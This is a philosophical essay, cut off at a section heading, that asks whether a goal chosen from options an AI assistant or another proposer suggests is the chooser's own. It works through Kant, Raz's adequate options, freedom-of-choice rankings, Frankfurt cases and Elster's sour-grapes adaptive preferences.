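# Choosing from a menu drawn up by someone else, and when the chosen end is still one's own

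## What it means to set one's own ends

People often choose a goal from a short list that somebody else wrote. A careers adviser suggests a few courses, or a financial planner outlines a few retirement plans, and the client picks one. Whether a goal chosen this way is the person's own is a question about personal autonomy, which is what philosophers call governing one's own life.

Suppose a 59-year-old surveyor sells her share in the firm and asks an AI assistant what to do with the next ten years, saying she wants to be useful. The assistant suggests four options: teach arithmetic to adults who missed it at school, join the volunteers restoring the river near her house, sit on the board of a housing charity, or write a history of the town. She thinks it over for a week and chooses teaching. Two years later she teaches three evenings a week and would defend the work to anyone, though she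 had never considered it before she read the list. Did she set this goal herself?

Nobody stopped the surveyor from doing anything, so her freedom is not in doubt. John Christman distinguishes freedom from autonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires without constraint and, on some views, with enough resources to make them effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic to begin with. A person can also be autonomous in general but lack autonomy over one particular thing, as an addicted smoker may with cigarettes. We can therefore doubt whether the surveyor is autonomous about this one goal without doubting her competence to run her life.

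An end is something a person aims at. Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (part of his 1797 *Metaphysics of Morals*), defined it as an object whose idea determines the will to an action that produces the object, so a wish that moves nobody to act is not yet an end. A means is whatever a person does or uses to bring an end about. People aim at a final end for its own sake and at an instrumental end for the sake of another, and one pursuit can be both. The surveyor may love teaching and also value it for getting her out of the house. Ends can also be more or less final. Richardson (1994), in *Ends in deliberation*, calls one end more final than another when a person recognises it as regulating or overriding the other. If the surveyor would drop the classes to look after a sick grandchild, the grandchild's welfare is the more final of the two ends.

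A menu is the set of options that someone offers a person, as distinct from all the options the person could take. An unoffered alternative is an option that the person could take or learn of but that the menu omits, such as the surveyor retraining as a ship's cook. The proposer is whoever or whatever draws up the menu. Here the proposer is an AI assistant, but elsewhere it is a person or an institution.

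A person is the author of an end when that end is properly her own. In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle contrasts the author of a motive with its victim. Someone with a strong phobia or an addiction finds in her own head a force that seems to afflict her and does not come from her goals and values. The surveyor does not feel this way about her evening classes, and any doubt about her authorship comes from the list she chose from.

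### Kant on having an end

Kant thought that only the person herself can set her ends. Other people can force her to act, and the action may serve an end of theirs, but, as he put it, "I cannot be forced to have an end". He argued that to have an end is to make some object one's end, which is an act of freedom, not an effect of physical nature. An end forced on someone would therefore be a free act that was not free, which is a contradiction. For example, a robber with a knife can make a man hand over his wallet, but the man does it to stay alive, not to enrich the robber.

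If threatening someone with a knife cannot give them an end, showing them four suggestions on a screen certainly cannot. The surveyor could have closed the window and gone for a walk. Teaching could become her end only if she made it so, and no one else could do that for her. It may seem to follow that whatever anyone picks from any menu is their own end, because picking it is what made it an end.

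This claims more than Kant's argument supports. He also wrote that a person can have no end except of her own making, but "making" an end can mean either adopting it or working out what it is to be. The contradiction arises only for adopting. Adopting an end that somebody else devised, as the surveyor did, involves no contradiction. Kant needed only the point about adoption, since he was arguing that ethics, unlike law, is concerned with ends and that a duty to have a certain end can only rest on self-constraint.

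So a menu doesn't undermine his claim, but the claim is little help in judging choices made from menus, because every end anyone has passes the test, including one picked from a rigged list after an hour of flattery. To tell better cases from worse ones, one has to look at the content of the end and who supplied it.

### Filling in a vague end

A second defence of the easy verdict is that the assistant had no influence on the surveyor's end. On this view, she already wanted a useful retirement, and the assistant only listed some ways of achieving it.

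The defence relies on the view that people's ends are given by what they happen to want, and that reason only works out the means. Wallace and Kiesewetter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, trace this view to David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, and also find it in the sociologist Max Weber. If this view is right, a proposer resembles a clerk who reads out train times to a traveller who has already decided to go to Leeds.

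But teaching arithmetic is itself the useful retirement, or a large part of it, whereas a train is only a way of getting to Leeds. The traveller leaves the train on reaching Leeds, while the useful retirement takes place during the teaching rather than beginning once it is over.

Kolnai (1962) argued in *Deliberation is of Ends* that we deliberate about ends. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* counts him, along with Bernard Williams, among those who hold that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. For them, finding a means to a fixed end is theoretical reasoning, like finding out any other fact, and so is not practical. The point about menus needs only a weaker claim, that the standard picture treats the end as fixed when people modify and abandon their ends while they deliberate. Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* finds this complaint in five of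 the anthology's contributors, including Kolnai, and considers it surely correct.

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives a good example of this. During the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, spent around half a billion francs on a transport system called Aramis. A traveller would sit down, enter a destination and ride there with no connections or stops. A commuter who hears this may well say that someone should build it. Millgram asks what they would build, since no supplier could bid on a part when nobody had finished deciding what the system was. The commuter has an end of a sort, but only under a very thin description, and the work of design consists in making that description more specific.

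Henry Richardson worked this idea out at book length. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from both deducing what to do from a rule and looking for means. He also foresees the objection that he may have won only a verbal point, since people may alter their ends as they think without doing so rationally. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), already contained a reply, which is that a person should specify an end in the way that gives the best fit among all her ends. For the surveyor, that would mean a kind of usefulness that leaves her weekends free for the grandchild and spares her the committee meetings she has always loathed. Some ways of filling in "useful" fit the rest of her life better than others, so her choice among them need not be arbitrary.

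"A useful retirement" is a thin description in Millgram's sense, and the four suggestions helped to specify it. Suppose the surveyor has a twin with the same tastes and the same wish to be useful, who asks the same question, gets a different list of four suggestions and ends up running a food bank. The sisters started with the same end and finished with different ones because their lists differed, so whoever supplies the specifications helps to set the end.

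How much the proposer contributes depends on how detailed the person's description was at the start. If the surveyor had asked where she could teach arithmetic to adults on weekday evenings, the answers would have been much like train times. It also depends on who works out which option fits the person's life. The assistant had one sentence from the surveyor about usefulness and knew nothing of the grandchild or the committees. She worked out the fit herself during her week of thought, which counts in favour of the end being her own, but she had only four options to consider.

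A follower of Hume can always say that she wanted satisfaction all along and that teaching is a means to it. But this doesn't make the assistant a clerk again, because "satisfaction" is at least as vague as "useful", and somebody still has to say what it would consist in for her.

### The regress

It would be too strict to count an end as a person's own only if its content began with her. The surveyor would fail this standard because the idea of teaching came from the assistant, but everyone else would fail it too, for every end they have.

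In her week of reflection, she preferred teaching to the river because she likes explaining things and does not like standing in cold water. She never chose to like explaining things, and perhaps she picked it up from her father. If she did decide at twenty to cultivate it, she must have decided on the basis of something else she already cared about, and we can then ask whether she chose that. In *Becoming authentic*, Mortimer (2025) describes the worry that although people do shape themselves, the preferences and values they use to do it ultimately come from where they happened to be born and who raised them.

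The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. His Basic Argument, the subject of *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, starts from the premise that people do what they do because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in certain mental respects. Nobody can be, because making oneself a certain way takes an earlier self with preferences of its own, and those need the same explanation. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts the argument to a change of values. If a person's new values continue her old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If they break with the old ones, she changes, but she is not the one who brings the change about. Callard thinks this problem can be avoided because the values a person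 is growing towards can explain the change.

Mortimer gives the example of Hana, who is in her late teens and has lived under the control of her parents and community. She feels that they foisted her deepest values on her, and she considers travelling or going to college to become her own person. But if she decides by her present values, her parents are still steering her indirectly, and she thinks that ignoring those values would be just as bad. Mortimer considers a principle that would explain her unease, that an authentic self is the product of a life in which one controlled what made one who one is. He rejects it as too demanding because few people have ever had such control.

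Accepting the sceptical result, that nobody is the author of any end, is consistent but ignores an obvious difference between Hana and the surveyor. Mortimer also imagines Hana later on, married and so afraid of her husband's family that she does whatever they tell her, including moving to a small town and joining a church. The surveyor took up teaching on a suggestion that she was free to ignore. A standard that both women fail cannot explain why Hana's case is so much worse.

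The better response is to stop requiring that one's ends originate in oneself. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), grant that everyone who governs herself is subject to influences whose power does not come from her own authority. A theory has to separate the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. They add that philosophers' accounts describe ideals that agents realise to various degrees, which makes sense of how a small child can grow into a self-governing adult without a first moment of self-creation. Christman similarly distinguishes basic autonomy from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Most adults must have basic autonomy if the notion is to support their responsibility and protect them from paternalism.

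Authorship of a single end is also a matter of degree. It depends, for instance, on how vague the end was when the proposer began to shape it and how much of the work of adapting it the chooser did. One could still insist on a threshold, but it would have to be set somewhere along these continuous scales.

Mortimer proposes a more radical remedy, denying that the self stops at the individual. On this view other people are literally parts of a person's self, so Hana can decide authentically by thinking things through with friends and trusted members of her community, then making the final decision. Mortimer suspects, but does not claim, that the argument extends to things that are not persons. An AI assistant might then belong to the self whose ends it helps to specify. That seems to dismiss the surveyor's question too quickly. If everything a person relies on became part of her, no proposal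 could come from outside, and the husband's family that the frightened Hana relies on would be part of her too. One would still need to say which partners in a decision count, which is nearly the same question as the one about menus.

### Three families of answer

If authorship does not need an origin in oneself, it must need something else, and philosophers have looked for it in three places.

On an endorsement account, which developed from work by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, an end is a person's own if, on reflection, they approve of having it. The surveyor would ask herself whether she is glad to be someone who wants to teach, and her answer would determine whether teaching is her own end.

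On a historical account, such as Christman's, an end is one's own only if one came to have it in the right way. Her contentment today would then not settle whether the end is her own, because that would depend on what happened between her first message to the assistant and her decision a week later.

Others ask whether the person had enough worthwhile and varied options, which Joseph Raz considers necessary for an autonomous life. In the surveyor's case, they would examine both the four suggestions and what she could have found without them.

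## The man in the pit: what a menu must contain

Raz defended the demand for worthwhile and varied options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by describing two people who lack them. A man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He cannot climb out, call for help or move about much, but he has enough food to stay alive, and after a while he no longer suffers. He can decide whether to eat or sleep now or a little later, and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce carnivorous animal that hunts her constantly. Staying alive takes all her wit, willpower and strength, and she never has a moment to think about anything except escaping the animal.

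The man and the woman both make choices all day, yet Raz thought neither was autonomous. The man's decisions don't affect how his life goes, and although the woman's affect hers greatly, the need to survive dictates all of them. Raz concluded that people need some options with long and pervasive consequences, some that hardly matter, and a fair range in between. The options must also differ from one another. He thought that someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses on identical plots has no real choice, compared with someone choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

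An adequate range of options is one of three conditions that Raz set for an autonomous life. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list the other two as appropriate mental abilities and independence. The mental abilities are those needed to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out, and independence is freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously* that the abilities belong to the person, the options to her context, and independence to her relations with other people.

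The man and the woman may be as clever as anyone, and nobody has threatened or tricked them, so they must lack options. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall uses the man in the pit to argue against philosophers who think that autonomy requires only the right psychology. These philosophers might also require independence from others, since a person with an exemplary psychology could still be under someone else's manipulative control. But the man in the pit has both, and he still cannot lead his life on his own terms. Brixel holds that duress from bad circumstances compromises autonomy, as coercion by other people does, which fits the woman on the island.

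Menus can have the same defects. If the assistant had offered the surveyor four colours of folder for her retirement papers, her choice would have been like those of the man in the pit. If she had gone bankrupt and an adviser had shown her three repayment schedules, only one of which would save her house, she would have been closer to the woman on the island. Neither menu alone would make her life unautonomous, because Raz's condition covers all of a person's options, not just those on one list. But a goal for the next ten years takes up a good part of a life, so we can reasonably ask what a menu of such goals should contain.

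### Why counting fails

The simplest answer is that it should contain as many options as possible. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived a ranking of this kind from three assumptions that each look harmless. They wanted to rank menus by how much freedom of choice they give, without using any information about what the chooser likes. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, states the assumptions, or axioms, in words:

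1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with only one option give the same freedom, because neither gives any choice.
2. Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option would alone.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank against each other.

The ranking must also be transitive: if menu A gives at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A gives at least as much as C. The only ranking that meets all these requirements orders menus purely by the number of options on them.

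Suppose one assistant offers the surveyor ten plans for teaching the same arithmetic course at the same library, with small differences in the evening and starting time. Another offers her three plans: teach the Monday class, restore the river, or write the town's history.

A menu with only the Tuesday class ties with a menu with only the river, by indifference. They still tie, by independence, when we add the Monday class and then the Wednesday class to both. So the Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday classes give as much freedom as the Monday class, the Wednesday class and the river. We can replace the Wednesday class in the second menu with the history by the same steps, so three classes on different evenings tie with three quite different plans. The Wednesday and Thursday classes together give more freedom than the Wednesday class alone, by monotonicity, and adding the Monday and Tuesday classes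 to both sides preserves the difference. Four near-identical classes, or ten, therefore give more freedom than the three different plans.

Pattanaik and Xu did not believe this either. They called counting a naive principle, and according to van Hees they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, so one of the axioms had to be rejected. They suspected the independence axiom. A red car adds little to a menu that already has a blue car, but much more to one that has only a train. The independence axiom rules out any such difference.

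Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, attributes the counting result mainly to the indifference axiom. He weakened the other two axioms in turn. First he required only that an extra option never reduce freedom, which leaves only counting and a ranking on which all menus tie. Then he also weakened independence, so that adding the same option to two menus could turn a difference into a tie but could not reverse it. The rankings that remain all count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. With a cap of three or lower, the surveyor's two menus tie. With a higher cap, or none, the ten classes rank higher. The three different plans never rank higher, so anyone who thinks they should must either drop the indifference axiom or give up even the weak form of independence.

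### Trying to measure variety

If counting fails because it ignores how different the options are, an obvious repair is to measure the differences. Van Hees reports that Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting groups of similar options. The ten classes then form a single group, so the three plans rank higher. But this method ignores degrees of difference. If a train, a bus and a glass of wine all count as dissimilar, a choice between a blue train and a red bus counts as giving as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

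Another proposal measures a menu by the distance between its two most different options. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, a citizen who may express only the most extreme opinions on the left and the right would have as much freedom of speech as one who may also express the opinions in between.

Van Hees's own attempt keeps the indifference axiom and changes independence. If two menus rank equally, adding the same option to both should favour the menu that is less like that option. If one menu already ranks higher, it should stay higher when the new option differs from it at least as much as from the other menu. An option's distance from a menu is its distance from the most similar option on that menu.

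This leads to a contradiction, although it sounds sensible. For example, the options might be holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three and four weeks. A menu with only the one-week holiday ties with a menu with only the four-week holiday. If we add the three-week holiday to both menus, the first beats the second, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. If we then add the two-week holiday to both, the first menu still wins, because two weeks is equally far from each menu. So the menu of one, two and three weeks beats the menu of two, three and four.

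If we add the two-week holiday before the three-week holiday, the same reasoning ranks the menu of two, three and four weeks highest. Van Hees gets another contradiction when he measures distance to the least similar option. His results don't rule out other measures of diversity, but they show how hard it is to replace counting with another simple score.

A proposer can see without such a score that the river and the town's history differ more than Monday and Tuesday do. Anyone claiming in general that one menu gives more freedom than another would need the score, and shouldn't base the claim on the length of the menus.

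### Number, variety and quality

Wall supposes for the sake of argument that we can perfectly measure the number and variety of options in a set, and calls the combined score the set's robustness. He then gives two reasons why a higher score is not always better for autonomy.

One reason is that people shape their lives partly by closing off options. Two people who marry as equals limit what they can do later, and if autonomy required the largest possible range of options at every moment, marrying would make them less autonomous. Wall holds that an autonomous person must be able to commit herself in this way, provided she keeps enough options afterwards. The surveyor could promise to teach for five years without making the goal any less her own.

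The other reason is that some options entice people. Wall's extreme case is the sirens in the story of Ulysses, whose song nobody can resist. Ordinary temptations leave people more control, but can still lead them to choose something they had considered beforehand and not wanted. Suppose the assistant had added a fifth suggestion, two days a week of well-paid consultancy for her old firm. If she knows she would drift into it and regret it, she has reason to prefer the shorter menu.

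But Wall also points out that people need to be open to new ways of living, and some of these will entice them too, as teaching enticed the surveyor. Wall's contrast between what a person wants before and after an option entices her works well for the consultancy, because the surveyor already had a view about it, but badly for teaching, which she had never considered. When a menu introduces something new, a person may have no earlier judgement to set against the attraction.

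Wall judges the quality of options by how well they serve the person's own outlook and by how worthwhile they really are. Four excellent charities would do little for the surveyor's autonomy if none of them interested her. Her history matters as well. Wall gives the example of a man who has built his life around a family farm, which the market then drives out of business. He may have other jobs to choose from, but he has lost the one he needs to continue the life he chose, and Wall calls an option of that kind vital. An assistant with only one sentence to go on cannot know whether surveying is vital to the surveyor. If it is, a menu without it has a serious gap, however varied the other options are.

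Because of such differences, Wall doubts that one standard of adequacy fits everybody. Raz had suggested a general test, that people need options which let them use all the capacities humans have an innate drive to exercise, such as moving about, imagining and forming attachments. Wall replies that the Old Order Amish could pass this test, though he does not think their community supports autonomy. A fuller list of capacities might answer this objection, but it still would not include the farmer's farm.

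Raz also held that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options, so a proposer cannot improve a thin menu by padding it with swindles. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) finds his claim that bad options do not matter too strong. Wall doubts it too, because a person may exercise her autonomy more fully when she deliberately rejects a worthless option for a good one. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, draws on T. M. Scanlon for a related reason: choosing expresses what a person cares about only if there was another option she could have rejected. Costella assumes that only meaningfully different options add to this value, which limits the value of padding. For example, nine more evenings for the same class would give the surveyor very little to reject.

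### Options one would not have taken

Alternatives that were never offered are harder to judge, because the surveyor never gets to reject them. She may have lost something when ship's cook was left off the menu, even if she would never have become one, whatever anyone had said to her.

A case in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) seems to support this. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person the man has longed to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke says that he stays willingly but is not at liberty to leave, and uses the case to distinguish doing something voluntarily from being free to do otherwise. In effect, the man's menu has only one option, which is the one he wants.

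Harry Frankfurt went further in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), where he attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide differently, he will make sure that Jones performs the action anyway. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done otherwise.

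Critics including David Widerker and Robert Kane replied that Black needs some sign of what Jones is going to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that something earlier determined it, and many defenders of the principle deny that anyone is responsible for such a decision. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

Whoever wins that argument, Frankfurt's main observation, that Black plays no part in explaining why Jones acted, is useful for thinking about menus. Suppose an engineer had been ready to rewrite the surveyor's menu if she leaned towards the river, but she leaned towards teaching from the start and the engineer never touched it. Her reasons for teaching would be the same as if the engineer had not been there. It would be strange to say that her end was less her own because of a rewrite that never happened.

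Yet she would lack control over what happens. Wall takes the distinction between having such control and getting what one would have chosen from Amartya Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). The surveyor's daughter might sign her up to teach because she knows her mother would choose it, and would have signed her up for the river if her mother had preferred that. The surveyor then gets what she would have chosen because she would have chosen it, but her daughter does the choosing. Wall thinks such a life is deficient even if the person is satisfied with it, because she does not shape it herself.

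Foster describes a similar loss caused by a menu. A graduate named Jill becomes a teacher after her society has ruled out most other occupations for her because it regards them as unsuitable for women. One of these is civil engineering, which she preferred. Foster adds that the flawed process might change our verdict even if she had ended up with the job she would have chosen freely. He follows Sen in distinguishing this process aspect of freedom from its opportunity aspect, which concerns what a person is able to achieve.

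A common method in economics measures the opportunity a menu offers by its best option alone. If Jill's favourite job is engineering, a menu with only engineering scores as high as a menu with engineering and nineteen other good careers. Foster points out that the other careers can have value if Jill is undecided and might come to prefer one of them. People who ask an assistant what to do with the next ten years usually ask because they are undecided.

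Wall also considers options that exist only in the chooser's mind. A person weighs what she thinks are several options and picks the only one she actually has. Locke's man is in this position if he has not tried the door. Wall says that a person who learned the truth would judge that her choice had lacked something significant, because autonomy depends on what she could have done as well as on what she did. This is more convincing for some choices than for others. Someone who learns that the door was stuck during a pleasant evening with a friend may well not mind, but someone who learns that she could never have left her profession in thirty years has more reason to think that she was not running her life, even if she loved the work.

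Philip Pettit asks for still more in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). He starts from Isaiah Berlin's comparison of options to doors. Pettit reads Thomas Hobbes as holding that a person is free if the door she pushes is open. Berlin required the other doors to be open too, since otherwise a prisoner could make himself free by no longer wanting to leave. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close the doors at will. If there were, people could keep the doors open by flattering him, and Pettit thinks gaining freedom that way is as absurd as gaining it by ceasing to want things.

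Black is a doorkeeper in this sense. Jones acts for his own reasons, but only because Black happens to approve of the result. Cote (2021), in *Measuring freedom, and its value*, measures freedom partly by how robustly options are available, so an option that would vanish if circumstances changed slightly need not count in full. Wall, however, thinks that wrongful interference often matters little beyond the options it removes. The extra harm to a person's options is tiny if a stranger she meets once interferes, but large if her employer or spouse does. By that reasoning, a proposer she consults every day deserves more scrutiny than one she consults once.

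Sen's and Pettit's points do not refute Frankfurt, because they concern a different matter. A person's end can be her own in the sense that she adopted it for her reasons, even if she had little control over what would have happened had her reasons been different. Lacking an option she would not have taken affects her control but need not affect her reasons.

With menus, though, it is hard to be sure what someone would not have taken. A week before she wrote to the assistant, the surveyor might have said that she would never teach arithmetic to adults. She had not thought about it, and it became attractive only after a suggestion and a week's reflection. Other options left off the menu might have appealed to her just as much if anyone had suggested them. "She would not have chosen it anyway" is a good defence of a menu only if it means that she would have turned the option down after learning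 about it and thinking it through.

### What exists, what she knows and what she can add

So asking whether an alternative was available is not enough, because the chooser may not have known of it, or may have known of it but been unable to add it to the menu.

For the man in the pit, the options do not exist, so no proposer could help him by drawing up a better list. The surveyor could train as a ship's cook, so that option does exist. But if it never crosses her mind, she can't weigh it against teaching or reject it, and it plays no part in her choice.

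Now suppose that she is still employed, but her firm is closing her department and sends her a form listing three other posts. She knows of a fourth vacancy, but the form has no space for it and the personnel office considers only the posts listed, so within the firm she can choose only from those three. The assistant's menu doesn't limit her in this way, because she can type in a fifth idea or simply go and do it.

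A blank line marked "other" would fix the firm's form for her, but not for a colleague who hasn't heard of any other vacancies. That colleague needs information, and the surveyor at her screen may need it too. If she asks the assistant what else she might do, it will probably give her more ideas, but they will still be the assistant's selection, and if it left out the food bank the first time, it may do so again. If she rings her twin, she will hear about the food bank at once.

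## The fox and the grapes: wanting only what is on offer

A person can also stop wanting an option because she cannot have it. When the firm's form arrives, it lists three posts, but the surveyor would still like the fourth vacancy, which it leaves out. A month later she tells a friend that the fourth post sounded dull anyway and that she would rather have the planning office. She may be right, but she has learned nothing new about either post.

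In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) called preferences like hers adaptive. He took his title from a fable. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He wants them but cannot reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts.

The title chapter of Elster's *Sour Grapes* uses the fable against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him. In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, and the utilitarian could not tell us what to do.

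If people come to want whatever is on a menu, their contentment afterwards is no evidence that the menu was good.

### How the grapes turn sour

The fox wants grapes that he cannot reach. He could end his frustration by getting the grapes or by ceasing to want them. Since he cannot get them, something in him lowers his opinion of them, and he feels better. Elster called this something a drive and said that it works behind the fox's back. The fox never decides to stop wanting the grapes, and if anyone asked why he had left them, he would talk about their taste and not the height of the trellis.

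Holton points out that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the grapes are not sour and the fox is mistaken about them. If he had instead lost his desire for them, or formed a desire not to eat them, he would have made no mistake. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, still counts the mistaken fox as a case of adaptation. The height of the trellis gives the fox a reason to hope that the grapes are sour but no evidence that they are, so his belief is a kind of wishful thinking prompted by the obstacle.

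Giving up on a first choice is easily mistaken for adapting one's preferences. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she has far too little talent to compose great music, and she takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law has not changed. It would be adaptive only if she also came to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would now choose it even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a fox who leaves to eat something worse, but still admits that the grapes looked sweet, has not adapted his preferences. The same is true of a fox who could reach the grapes by a dangerous climb and decides that they are not worth a broken leg, because he has only learned how risky it is to get them.

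So we need to ask which alternatives a person prefers her choice to. By ticking "planning office" on the form, the surveyor shows only that she prefers it to the other two posts listed. She resembles the fox because she told her friend she would also take it over the unlisted fourth post.

Elster contrasted the fox's response with character planning, in which people knowingly fit their aims to their limits. If the surveyor's knees gave out, she might give up hillwalking and learn to enjoy watching birds from a bench, knowing why she was doing so. Holton mentions Stoics and Buddhists, who want their desires to fit the world and work to make them fit. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reports two further differences Elster noticed. The fox's process tends to overshoot, so he despises the grapes when he needed only to stop longing for them, whereas a planner can adjust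 her wants by just as much as her situation requires. A planner also usually comes to think better of what she can have, while the fox thinks worse of what he cannot have.

Character planning has its own limits. Elster admitted in his preface that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their characters. People can't bring about some states by trying to, as insomniacs know from trying to fall asleep. Similarly, the surveyor can watch birds from the bench every morning and still find them boring.

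### Putting up a ladder

Elster also gave a test for ruling out that necessity shaped a want. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, her want does not come from having no alternative. It may still have a bad origin, such as hypnosis, but it is not sour grapes. The fox fails this test because he wants to leave the grapes alone and is not free to eat them.

The person must know that she has this freedom, and she must have had it while the want was forming. If the want formed without it, the best we can do is restore the missing option and see whether her want changes.

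Suppose we lean a ladder against the trellis. The fox must see it and believe it will hold him. The climb must also be easy, since otherwise he might refuse it for the good reason that he dislikes climbing. We should also leave him alone with it, because if he has spent a month telling everyone that the grapes are sour, he may not want to be seen eating them.

If the fox runs straight up the ladder, his contempt for the grapes depended on his not being able to reach them. But this doesn't prove that the contempt formed without his awareness. A fox who had deliberately trained himself to like turnips, because they were what he had, might run up too, and there was nothing wrong with his liking for turnips.

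If he stays on the ground, we can't tell why. He may never have much liked grapes, or, like the fox Holton imagines, he may have acquired a positive desire not to eat them that has outlived the obstacle that produced it. The surveyor's firm could reopen the fourth post and promise to consider her for it on equal terms. If she applied the next morning, her friend could fairly tease her. If she did not, the friend could not be sure whether she had been right about the post all along or had permanently talked herself out of wanting it.

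Restoring an option can also be difficult or impossible. Nobody can give a woman of sixty the choice of career she lacked at twenty. A test that requires restoring the option is most useful for menus, because adding a line to a form is easy.

### The explanation he could not accept

Elster approved of character planning and disapproved of sour grapes, although in both a person's wants change because of what she believes she cannot have. Colburn agrees with these verdicts but thinks Elster did not adequately explain them. Elster never found a definition of autonomy that satisfied him, so he treated autonomous wants as those left after removing the ones that irrational mechanisms produce. This is circular as an explanation of why the fox's mechanism is bad for autonomy, because we have to know that the mechanism is bad before we can remove the wants it produces.

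Colburn finds three accounts in Elster's book of how the fox differs from the planner, and rejects them all. On one account, the fox's wants change through a purely causal process, while the planner deliberately shapes her own. But the planner's decision also has causes, unless planning frees people from causation, and Elster gave no argument that it does.

Another suggestion is that the fox's preferences change unconsciously, while the planner's change consciously. But most preferences form without anyone noticing. People rarely cultivate a desire for lunch or sleep, and an account of autonomy that faulted nearly all eating and sleeping would be absurdly strict.

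Colburn also challenges the remaining contrast, between wants shaped by a drive and wants shaped by a person's preferences about what to want. This contrast looks better because it connects Elster with the endorsement accounts of Frankfurt and Dworkin. But in an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband hates washing his dishes and wishes she didn't. If she comes to like it because of that wish, she counts as a planner under this contrast. Yet the wish may itself be sour grapes, formed because her society has no place for an independent-minded woman. Colburn also describes someone who is always ravenous and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food to get as much of it as possible. Her hunger governs her other wants, as a drive might, but she knows exactly what she is doing.

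Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her pursuits valuable if she reflects on them, though she need not actually have done so. A scientist who never sat down to compare curing cancer with playing the piano can still have decided for herself. A person's reflection must also be independent, and covert influence is one thing that destroys independence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment but is hidden from her, and would no longer explain the commitment if she could see it.

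In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and at the interval the audience wants ice-cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they were told about the frames, they might still want it, but their explanation would have to change. Either they would find their own reasons for wanting it, or the desire would become an unwelcome craving.

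A person's own account of her commitments is usually a good part of the true account. If a harpist says that he practises because playing well is worthwhile, an onlooker will explain his practising by saying that he believes this. But an onlooker who knows about the frames will ignore the cinema audience's own reasons for wanting raspberry ripple. Colburn thinks people in that position are not deciding for themselves, because something they cannot be aware of has determined what they choose.

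The fox is in that position too. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, while we say it is because the trellis is too high for him to reach them, and he could not accept our explanation and still believe his own. The birdwatcher would give our explanation of her preference herself. Colburn concludes that sour grapes always involve a covert explanation and that character planning never does. He allows that a person who failed to change her wants openly might hire an expert to change them covertly, in which case she would know that she had decided to use the expert's methods but not what they were.

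In the cinema example, a manager put the frames in the film, but nobody tricked the fox. Some philosophers define manipulation as covert influence by another person. Colburn's condition doesn't require another person, which makes it useful for menus, because a list can lead people to despise what it omits even if its writer didn't intend this.

The account works best for a fox with a false belief. Enoch's teenager might say cheerfully that she lost interest in composing when she found out she was no good at it, and that she would not go back now even if she became good at it. She need not think any worse of music, and knowing why she lost interest need not bring the interest back. If so, her wants have adapted to her options without planning and without anything covert. Colburn would have to say that this is not the kind of adaptation he means. That seems right, although it makes sour grapes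 a narrower category than "wanting what one can get".

It also suggests an easier experiment than the ladder. The friend could tell the surveyor that she stopped liking the fourth post because she couldn't apply for it. If the surveyor then gives up her low opinion of the post, that opinion depended on her not knowing what caused it.

### Who moved the grapes

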